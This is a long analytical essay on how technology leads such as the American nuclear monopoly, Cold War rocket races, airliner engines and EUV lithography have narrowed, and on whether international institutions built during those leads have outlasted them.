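# How technology leads have narrowed, and which institutions built during them have lasted

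## What is a technology lead, and when has an institution outlasted it?

A technology lead is how far, in time or quality, one state or firm is ahead of the next in a stated capability, such as building steel warships, laying undersea telegraph cables or enriching uranium. Rivals have usually caught up, in anything from a few years to several decades. While a lead lasted, the leading state often helped write international rules for the technology and joined other states in founding bodies to administer them. Some of those rules still bind governments long after that state lost its lead, while others lapsed within a generation.

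Scholars of international relations have studied rules of this kind since the 1970s, largely to find out whether they have any force beyond the power of the states behind them. More recently, in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, was a precedent for regulating technology. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, examines that comparison in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She cautions that simple analogies underrate how complicated global governance is, and that the past offers lessons but no model to copy.

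### Ahead in what?

A state can lead in first demonstration, by showing before anyone else that a technology works. It can lead in usable numbers, with enough working units and trained operators to matter in a war or a market. Or it can lead in economic use, when its factories, farms and offices have adopted the technology more widely than anyone else's. A monopoly is the extreme case, in which nobody else has the capability.

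The Soviet Union was ahead on one of these measures and behind on the others. It flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October, but by 1961 it had deployed only a handful of such missiles, fewer than the United States had. It was even further behind in ordinary industry. A 1969 Central Intelligence Agency assessment, quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), found no major branch in which the technology that Soviet plants actually used matched, on average, that of the United States or Western Europe. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* criticizes analysts for judging a country's technological strength by patents, scientific papers and research spending. These figures measure invention but not diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others.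 The article finds a similar gap between invention and use in China.

The choice of measure can change the length of a lead by decades. A lead in first demonstration ends when a rival does the same thing, even if the leader's advantage in usable numbers is still growing. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in August 1949, but for years afterwards it added bombs faster than the Soviet Union did. Two historians can therefore put the American nuclear lead at four years and at twenty without disagreeing, because they are using different measures.

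### Institutions, organisations and norms

An institution, in this literature, is a lasting set of rules between states, with or without an organisation to run it. Political scientists call an institution that governs a single field, such as trade or nuclear exports, a regime. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), a review of the research on regimes, gives the standard definition, by the political scientist Stephen Krasner. A regime has principles (beliefs about how the world works and what is right), norms (standards of behaviour, put as rights and obligations), rules (specific instructions to do or not do something) and procedures for making decisions together. States' expectations converge around these.

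An international organisation is a body founded by states, usually with a permanent staff. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) counts only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Unlike a set of rules, an organisation can act, for example by sending inspectors or lending money. The nuclear field has both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has no permanent secretariat of its own, and the IAEA, which is eleven years older, carries out the inspections.

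Governments can also abolish an organisation and keep the institution. When they dissolved the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of the organisation's activities. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni observes, it is harder to tell when an institution that never had an organisation has ended, because nobody votes to close it. It ends when its rules stop affecting what states do.

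A norm, in the broader sense that matters for these cases, is a shared expectation about proper conduct that holds even where no treaty enforces it. (Krasner's norms are one component of a regime; a norm can also stand alone.) This raises an awkward problem of evidence, and Hasenclever and colleagues describe three ways round it, each with a known fault:

- Researchers can watch whether states comply. Critics reply that this is circular if the researcher then uses the norm to explain the compliance.
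- They can listen to how states talk about a breach, since a government that offers excuses for breaking a norm is in a way conceding that the norm exists. But it is hard to say how widely states must share an understanding before it counts.
- They can read the treaties, which is easy, except that rules on paper may describe nobody's practice.

Of the three guides to whether an institution has outlasted a lead, the treaty text is the weakest, because it can remain unchanged even after states stop following it. Compliance is better evidence where the rules are specific. Where no treaty exists, the reaction to a breach is often the only evidence.

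### Four outcomes

After the founder's lead has shrunk, an institution may still work as before, with members following the original rules and those rules achieving their intended purpose.

The institution may instead work under renegotiated rules. Members have changed the quotas, the voting weights or the list of participants, and they comply with the new version. An institution that changes in this way has not failed. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) argue in *Justice, Equality, and the Robustness of International Regimes* that a rule change after a shock proves nothing until one has checked whether states obey the new rules. *Imperfect adaptation*, a study of how the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund adjust to power shifts among their members, concludes that such adjustment is possible but rarely easy, and even more rarely perfect.

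An institution can continue to exist while making little progress on its mandate. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls these institutions "zombies". Their offices stay open and some routine work continues. She counts an organisation as alive only if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its stated goals.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni distinguishes five ways an institution can end. Its founding treaty can expire, as the European Coal and Steel Community's did in 2002. Its members can dissolve it, as they did the Warsaw Pact in 1991. They can also replace it with a successor, merge it into another organisation, or stop using it. Like earlier researchers, she treats an institution as ended after ten years without any sign of activity, even if it still exists in law.

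It is not always clear whether an institution has lasted. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic grouping in North Africa, held no full meeting between 1994 and 2012 and then held one. It is harder still to decide whether a successor is the same institution. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid wound down, members kept meeting but achieved less and less, and in 1961 they turned the body into the OECD, which compares and reviews national economic policies. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, treats this as one organisation that stagnated, changed and then revived. Under the rule that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni takes from international lawyers, a deep change of mandate or membership makes a new organisation, which suggests that the OECD is a different institution from the OEEC.

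When it is unclear whether an institution has lasted or been replaced, the best test seems to be whether its successor mainly does the same work. If so, the institution has lasted under renegotiated rules, even if the organisation's legal identity has changed. The OEEC's central task was to allocate American aid, which the OECD does not do, so by this test the OEEC ended, although its members clearly thought the forum worth keeping.

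### What counts as outlasting a lead

A case has to get through three questions, in this order:

1. Who led in the technology when states founded the institution, and in which sense of "led"?
2. Did that lead then shrink?
3. Did the institution still do its work afterwards?

The order follows from the meaning of robustness, which Hasenclever and colleagues define as a regime's capacity to withstand an outside shock without becoming less effective. Because this capacity shows only under strain, they set aside regimes that have not yet met a shock and compare only those that have met shocks of similar strength. One of the shocks on their list is the closing of the power gap between a hegemon (a state strong enough to found and support international rules largely on its own terms) and the other members. An institution whose founder's lead never shrank is therefore untested, and counts as neither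 a success nor a failure.

"Its work" has to mean the work that states founded it to do. The Economic Community of West African States was founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies. It achieved little on trade, but in 1990 it began moving into peacekeeping, where it has a good reputation. Although it is an active organisation, it would be odd to cite it as proof that trade agreements last.

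An institution's survival after its founder loses a technology lead is weak evidence that it can last without that founder's power, partly because the founder may still be strong. A lead in one technology is only part of a state's power. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, but it still had the world's largest economy and could keep an institution going with money and pressure. A broader decline does more to weaken a founder's hold on the bodies it created. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes a declining founder losing voting shares, the ability to assemble majorities, and its special relationship with the staff. A state can lose a technology lead without losing any of these.

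Von Borzyskowski and a co-author studied withdrawals across 532 organisations from 1909 onwards. They found that withdrawals in general do not cause an organisation to end, but that the exit of founding members can hasten its end. Surprisingly, the exit of economically powerful states seemed to help organisations survive, often because reform or the state's return followed. What happens when a founder falls behind but stays is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a founder leaves, and vice versa.

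The other possibility is that the institution no longer constrains anyone, or never did. Some scholars whom Gray cites suspect that states mostly join organisations that ask for what they would have done anyway. Even an active institution may not constrain its members. The Caribbean Community regularly holds meetings and issues plans and communiqués, but Gray's 2026 brief reports that its members chronically fail to carry them out. The brief also warns against writing off every quiet body, because a dormant organisation keeps its legal authority and records at little cost, and governments can revive it.

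Some rules also need little support to last. In what game theorists call a coordination problem, such as agreeing on a common technical standard, every state is best off doing what the others do, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement. Arms limits often pose a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating while the other complies. Hasenclever and colleagues study only regimes of the second kind, because the first kind are inherently stable. A signalling standard that survives a shift of power is therefore much weaker evidence of an institution's strength than an arms limit that survives one.

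The test must also be able to support the sceptics. An essay on the website E-International Relations attributes to Susan Strange and John Mearsheimer the view that institutions only reflect the distribution of power and change when it shifts. If so, institutions should lose their force or change once the founder's lead has gone. But even sceptics allow for some delay, because renegotiation takes effort and governments do not reconsider their interests every year. Survival for five years after a lead has closed would therefore be weak evidence against their view, and much stronger evidence would be fifty years of compliance with rules that a rival had good reason to break.

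### Why the famous cases mislead

People collecting cases will think first of institutions that still exist, which biases the answer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni complains that most research on robustness looks at a handful of long-lived organisations. The large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War has few references to alliances that dissolved once the threat had passed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the features that supposedly kept NATO going were also present in alliances that failed. Gray makes a similar complaint about studies that claim to explain international organisations in general but rely on the European Union or the North American Free Trade Agreement.

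Fame is also correlated with survival in statistical data. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) found that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and that only twenty-one major organisations have died since 1815.

Databases of organisations correct some of this, but they have errors and omissions of their own. Gray found one study that treated a Central American organisation as existing continuously from 1951 to 1992, although it had folded after 1973. No list of organisations includes proposals that came to nothing. Of these flaws, that omission most weakens any argument about when states should found institutions, because it leaves out the leaders who tried and failed.

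### Two claims that people run together

Even if technology leads are temporary, it does not follow that a leader should found institutions and write the rules while it is ahead. The leader may see no reason to accept limits on itself at that point. States that are behind may refuse rules that would keep them there, particularly if they expect to catch up soon. On that reasoning, the best time comes later, when the gap has narrowed enough for both sides to want limits.

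An older theory, the "theory of hegemonic stability", also combines a claim about founding institutions with one about their survival. As Keohane (1982) describes it in *The demand for international regimes*, the concentration of power in one dominant state helps strong regimes to develop, and the fragmentation of power is associated with their collapse. If both claims are true, a leader has little reason to hurry, because whatever it founds will collapse when it loses its lead. The advice to build early therefore requires the first claim to be true and the second to be false, or at least slow to take effect. Keohane objects mostly to the second claim, arguing that the theory cannot explain why regimes change later than power does, or why some institutions in a field outlast others. These objections give some support to building early, but they leave open whether a lead makes founding easier.

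The two claims also need different evidence. Showing that leads are temporary requires dates. Showing that a lead is the best time to build requires comparing institutions that states founded during a lead with those they founded near parity, and counting the failed attempts as well. The nuclear case is hard to classify because the answer depends on how the lead is measured. The American monopoly produced no system of international control, and Röhrlich notes that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build after the Second World War. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, partly to claim leadership of the new field. The Soviet Union had first tested a bomb four years earlier, so the American lead was over if measured by first demonstration, but the United States was still far ahead in usable numbers of weapons.

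## How long have leads in strategic technologies lasted?

Cold War technology leads are the easiest to date, because the United States and the Soviet Union pursued the same weapons and rockets at the same time. The table lists seven of their races, with the first state to reach each milestone, the second, and the time between them.

| Milestone | First | Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
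| Two-stage thermonuclear bomb, first test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | under 1 month |
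| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |
| Stealth aircraft, first flight of a type that later entered service | United States, 18 June 1981 | Russia, 29 January 2010 | 28 years 7 months |

Six of the seven gaps are about five years or less, and most would change if the milestone were slightly different. In August 1953, nine months after the first American thermonuclear test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. The table uses the Soviet test of November 1955 because that bomb had the two-stage design on which later weapons relied. Similarly, the American astronaut who flew in May 1961 did not reach orbit. The United States first put a person into orbit in February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union.

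The missile race even has two winners. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile first, by fifteen months. But the United States declared its Atlas missile operational in September 1959, and the Soviet armed forces formally accepted theirs only in January 1960. (Some accounts have a Soviet launch site ready earlier in 1959, which would reverse the order again.)

The stealth figure is the least secure because it depends on how stealthy the second aircraft has to be. The Russian aircraft in the table is the prototype of the Su-57, which some analysts doubt is stealthy enough to count. Using China's J-20 instead makes the gap a year longer. The gap is about thirty-four years if measured from the American F-117's entry into service in 1983 to the J-20's in 2017. Under any reasonable definition, it is far from the other six.

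### The nuclear lead by different measures

The American nuclear lead lasted about three decades when measured by warheads, rather than the four years before the first Soviet test. The figures below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a year-by-year series posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition, and the ratios are calculated from them.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
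|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1957 | 6,444 | 660 | 10 |
| 1959 | 15,468 | 1,060 | 15 |
| 1961 | 24,126 | 2,471 | 10 |
| 1963 | 29,459 | 4,238 | 7 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 |

The ratio fell sharply in the first four years, stayed between roughly 10 and 15 for the rest of the 1950s, and then fell again. The absolute difference, however, grew every year, from 234 warheads in 1949 to more than 25,800 in 1965. The ratio is probably the better guide to military advantage once both sides have enough weapons to destroy each other's cities.

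The Soviet warhead total passed the American one only around 1978, about thirty-three years after the first American test. By then the United States had been cutting its stockpile for a decade. The American total peaked at 31,255 warheads in fiscal 1967 and was down to 22,217 by late 1989, according to a 2010 Pentagon fact sheet quoted in Tsui's collection *Number of Nuclear Warheads* (2000, with later additions). The Soviet Union thus caught up partly because it kept building and partly because the United States had chosen to keep fewer warheads.

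The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in launchers for intercontinental missiles around 1970, but it never caught up in the total number of nuclear warheads built. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the United States had produced more than 66,500 warheads since 1945, and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000.

Errors in the warhead series could move the date of parity by a year or two, but they could not shorten a lead of three decades to four years. The series' American figures up to 1950 agree with Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, but its American figure for 1965 is some 700 warheads above the official all-time maximum. The Soviet figures are less certain still. Kristensen and Norris note that Russia has released very little about the size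 of its stockpile, so outsiders have to estimate it.

American officials misjudged even the simplest of these measures. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 US intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet test came a few months after the report. The US monopoly lasted four years, about half as long as the report's most likely date implied.

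### How many states follow

A leader can lose its monopoly to one rival and keep its lead over almost everyone else. Britain tested a nuclear bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. Robichaud recounts that only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have built one since, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and about two dozen others keep some of the technical means to make them.

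Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that fewer states adopt a military innovation when it costs more and requires more reorganisation of the armed forces. It compares the spread of modern battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

Aircraft carriers fit the pattern in which a second country catches up quickly but few others follow. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the United States and Japan each had a carrier by the end of 1922, so Britain's lead over its nearest rival lasted less than four years. Yet only those three navies used carriers on a large scale in the Second World War, and by a rough count, fifteen have operated one for fixed-wing aircraft at any time. Most of the world's navies have never tried to close the gap.

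### How long technologies take to reach everyone else

Economists have far more data on civilian technologies than anyone has on weapons. The best-known study, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including steamships, railways, the telegraph, electricity, personal computers and the internet. It estimates the adoption lag for each technology and country, which is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in that country.

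Statistics offices seldom record when a technology was first used, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, use climbs steeply just after a country adopts a technology because each improved version adds a great deal. As versions accumulate, each new one adds less and the curve flattens, so a flatter curve indicates earlier adoption. The model attributes the amount of use to a country's income and productivity, which keeps a poor early adopter from looking like a late one. They used American data to set how fast curves flatten in general.

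For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. These dates are implied by the model and may not match the year a steamship first sailed under the country's flag. The method gave implausible answers, such as adoption more than ten years before the invention, for 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. The results use only the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise.

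Across those 836 cases, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35, with a standard deviation of 39 years. (The version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010 gives an average of 45.) A tail of very slow cases raises the average above the median. Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 per cent, so the lag depends more on the technology than on the country.

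Adoption lags have also shortened. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years. Some of that contrast is an artefact of the data, which stop in 2003. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983, so no lag longer than twenty years could appear, and countries that had not yet adopted it drop out. But they found nearly the same rate of shortening among technologies invented before 1950, for which this problem is much smaller. The trend is probably real, though somewhat exaggerated for recent technologies.

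Later studies of more technologies have changed the average lag only a little. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the model to 25 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, adds digital and renewable-energy technologies, for a total of 31, and finds an average of 41 years. It also finds that lags fell from about 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to about 15 years for post-2000 ones.

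*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* reports that even after developing economies adopt technologies, they use them about half as intensively as advanced economies do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converge in their use of a given technology at an average rate of 4 per cent a year, which closes half of a gap in about seventeen years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

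The lag of 40-odd years runs from a technology's invention to its adoption in the average country. It doesn't measure the typical technology lead, because most of these technologies were for sale and the competitor that matters most to a leader is its closest one, which is rarely average. Japan was as slow as Latin America to adopt steamships but took up oxygen-furnace steelmaking five years sooner than other rich countries.

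Using a technology is also much easier than making it. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread round the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Those users had access to a service that an American company ran, but their countries had not acquired the ability to build one.

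### Leads that have stayed open

Some leads have lasted far longer than any in the Cold War table. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans learned to make it only in the eighteenth century. Modern examples are shorter, but in these cases, unlike those of the bomb and the satellite, the leader keeps improving the technology while others try to catch up.

The jet engine spread quickly as an invention. Germany flew the first jet aircraft in August 1939, and Britain followed 21 months later, in May 1941. The lead in making the best engines has lasted much longer. A small group of American and European companies has dominated the market for large airliner engines since wide-body aircraft arrived around 1970, and each generation of engines has burned less fuel and run longer between overhauls. China bought Russian engines for its fighters for decades and now builds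 its own. Its C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, still flies in 2026 on engines from CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran. The intended Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has yet to enter airline service. China therefore looks nearly level in fighter engines but half a century behind in airliner engines.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on computer chips, is a more recent and clearer case. The Dutch company ASML shipped the first pre-production machines in 2010, and chipmakers were using its machines for volume production by about 2019. Nikon and Canon, its competitors in earlier generations of lithography, gave up on the technology. As of 2026, no other company sells such a machine. ASML has also begun delivering a second generation with sharper optics, so in one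 respect a newcomer now has further to catch up.

ASML's nearest known challenger is Chinese. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips, and that the government was aiming for working chips by 2028. Meeting that goal would show only that the prototype can make a chip. ASML's customers need machines that run day and night, and a Chinese machine might take years longer to become that reliable.

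### Is there an average?

The median gap across the seven rows of the Cold War table is 37 months, and the mean is about 73 months. These averages are unreliable, because removing the stealth aircraft alone lowers the mean to 28 months.

Leads that are still open add to the problem, because their final length is unknown. Leaving them out biases any average downwards, since the longest leads are the most likely to be missing. Adding large airliner engines and extreme-ultraviolet lithography to the seven races moves the median to 49 months, as both leads are already longer than that, but the mean can no longer be calculated. The number of open leads to add is also arbitrary, because we have no complete list of strategic technologies to sample fairly.

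The seven races also had the same two competitors, each able to spend enormous sums on catching up. For races like these, three to four years is a defensible first guess at the time until a rival's first success, though stealth aircraft took about nine times as long. The guess does not predict when the rival will match the leader in numbers. After its first bomb, the Soviet Union took almost three more decades to match the United States' nuclear stockpile, which the United States was by then reducing.

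## Why do leads narrow, and what keeps them from narrowing?

A rival that starts late knows the technology works, can skip approaches that failed, and can steal, hire or buy part of what it lacks. Scholars call this the "advantage of backwardness", an idea they take from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. It helps explain why the Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb only four years after the United States, but not why countries with plenty of money have needed decades to copy a stealth aircraft or an airliner engine.

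### Proof that it works

Soviet physicists understood the principle of the bomb well before 1945. By 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that about ten kilograms of the right material would be enough. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had openly published. Yet the Soviet bomb project stayed small throughout the war, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In May 1945 its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory.

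The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Stalin's spies had told him about the American bomb long before Hiroshima, so the bombing changed his priorities more than it changed what he knew.

On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, released an outline of how the United States had made the bomb, written by the physicist Henry Smyth (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). The outline, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, identified which methods of producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) had worked. Smyth warned in the preface that secrecy had forced him to leave out many interesting developments.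 Groves thought that newspapers would reveal the broad picture anyway and that the details were what needed protecting. Critics at the time replied that the broad picture was exactly what a newcomer needed.

The Soviet Union quickly published a Russian translation of the report. It included, word for word, a sentence about a by-product of fission that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. American officials had removed that sentence from their second edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report closely. (The British edition also kept the sentence, so the translators did not necessarily have the rare first printing.) The report probably saved the Soviet Union little time, because Soviet spies had already supplied much more information, but it would have been more useful to a state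 without spies.

Rosenthal and Stern, whose 2019 work appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, call the possibility of a bomb "the greatest secret", and Hiroshima revealed it. Some scientists argued in the late 1940s that this was the only secret that mattered. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that they were trying to resist calls for more secrecy. They assumed that secrecy was meant to keep the monopoly for ever, but Groves and other well-informed generals wanted only to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive. By the generals' standard, secrecy could be worthwhile even though the rival succeeded in the end.

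### What the spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also told them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which can set off a simple bomb too early and ruin the explosion. Soviet scientists could not yet have discovered this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design, and Khariton later told Holloway that this was because of the pressure to build it quickly. Fuchs was one of several sources. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of stolen reports, mostly American, in the secret police's safes.

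Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range in November 1950, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017) gives a first-hand account of Georgy Flerov, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, saying that the spies had saved one or two years at most. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cited estimates of about two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, a popular account, calls an estimate of two years conservative. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reported Holloway's own, less precise estimate as "months or even years".

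Dean and Flerov had reasons to bias the figure in opposite directions. Dean, an American official, could blame a spy for the loss of the monopoly, while Flerov, a Soviet physicist, would want credit for his colleagues' work. Their near agreement is mildly reassuring, though there is no record of either calculating the figure. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate it, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and redid the work independently.

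A bomb design also saves no time without the fissile material to build the bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. Its search party in Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, believed had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later the project had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. If the plutonium supply determined the date of the test, the bomb design, the most famous thing Fuchs stole, may have mattered less than early news of which production methods worked. If the Soviet test had come one or two years later, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years.

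### People who take it with them

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial techniques at home by law. An act of 1718 penalised people who recruited skilled workers for foreign countries, and later acts banned the export of textile machinery. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for the United States, posing as a farm labourer and carrying no drawings. In Rhode Island the merchant Moses Brown had bought American copies of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine but could not make them work properly. Slater rebuilt the machinery, and it began spinning in December 1790, nineteen years after Arkwright set up his first water-powered mill.

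In 1824 Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating, and in 1843 it repealed the last restrictions on exporting machinery. By then foreign workshops were building their own machines, and British machine makers complained that the laws were driving customers away. It is hard to tell how much the laws had delayed foreign competitors. Americans began spinning cotton by water power in 1790, nineteen years after Arkwright built his mill at Cromford, but for much of that time they were fighting a war and had little capital for factories.

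After 1945 the Soviet Union took skilled people by force, including, by Holloway's figure, about 200 Germans for uranium enrichment and related work. Nikolaus Riehl helped set up uranium metal production and received the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour after its first atomic test. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, calls the Germans' overall contribution controversial, partly because Americans in the 1950s liked to credit captured Germans with everything the Russians achieved. None of the Germans could have done what Slater did, because no one person could know most of what a plutonium industry needed, as a mechanic could for a spinning mill.

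### Buying it

In 1946 the British government, which wanted the trade, allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union several dozen jet engines, including the Nene, then one of the most powerful in the world. Soviet jets had been flying on copies of German wartime engines with less than half the thrust. Soviet engineers took the Nene apart and put their own version into production. It powered the MiG-15 fighter, which first flew at the end of 1947 and was outclassing most Western aircraft over Korea by November 1950. The Soviet Union still had to design the aircraft and learn to make the engine's heat-resistant alloys, but the purchase spared it several years of engine development. (From 1949 the Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee, CoCom, partly to prevent sales like this one.)

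Buying engines to copy has worked much less well for China. It had Russian fighter engines to study for decades before it could replace them with its own. Engines had probably become harder to copy, since it seems unlikely that Chinese engineers of the 1990s were less able than Soviet engineers of the 1940s.

### When the leader starts a new race

A leader can also shrink its own lead by introducing something better. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain's Royal Navy commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three older battleships and was faster than any of them. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, emphasise that it made Germany's recent investment obsolete. But it also made Britain's much larger fleet obsolete, so Britain was only one ship ahead in the new type of battleship.

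Holding back would probably not have preserved Britain's older lead. According to The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Japan and the United States had the idea first but built their ships more slowly. Other countries would have built this type of ship anyway, so Britain could only decide whether to be first.

Germany commissioned its first equivalent of *Dreadnought* in October 1909, less than three years after the British ship. Gilli and Gilli estimate that full imitation took three to five years, even though Germany caused itself a good deal of delay. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that bigger ships would lose him political support, so his navy ignored intelligence about the British design and held back research on turbines. German industry made up for the delay. By 1911 even firms without foreign partners were building modern turbines, and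 six inches of Krupp armour protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. Britain had lost its lead in quality, but it kept its lead in numbers by outspending Germany and entered the war in 1914 with many more of the new ships.

### Know-how that documents leave out

Moses Brown's useless spinning machines are an early example of a problem that sociologists now discuss as tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes the usual distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could.

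MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. As they wrote in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to do much of the inventing again.

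Something like this has happened on a small scale. The United States made a classified material called Fogbank for its warheads in the 1980s. When it needed more, it found few records, and almost all the experts had left or retired. According to Gilli and Gilli, making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

An American experiment in the 1960s seems to show the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. After about two and a half years, they had a design that experts reportedly thought would work.

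But the three physicists never had to build their bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs besides the will to build one, and most of the list is separate from design: fissile material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. The experiment is good evidence that published physics had made the design much easier than it was in 1943, but it has little bearing on how long factory staff take to learn their work, which probably now causes most of the delay from tacit knowledge.

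### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli extend the argument to modern weapons in general. They reason that an imitator saves time only if two conditions hold. It must already have the laboratories, machine tools and trained people needed to use what it learns (its "absorptive capacity"), and it must be able to acquire the leader's know-how. They believe that growing complexity has undermined both conditions since the late nineteenth century. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

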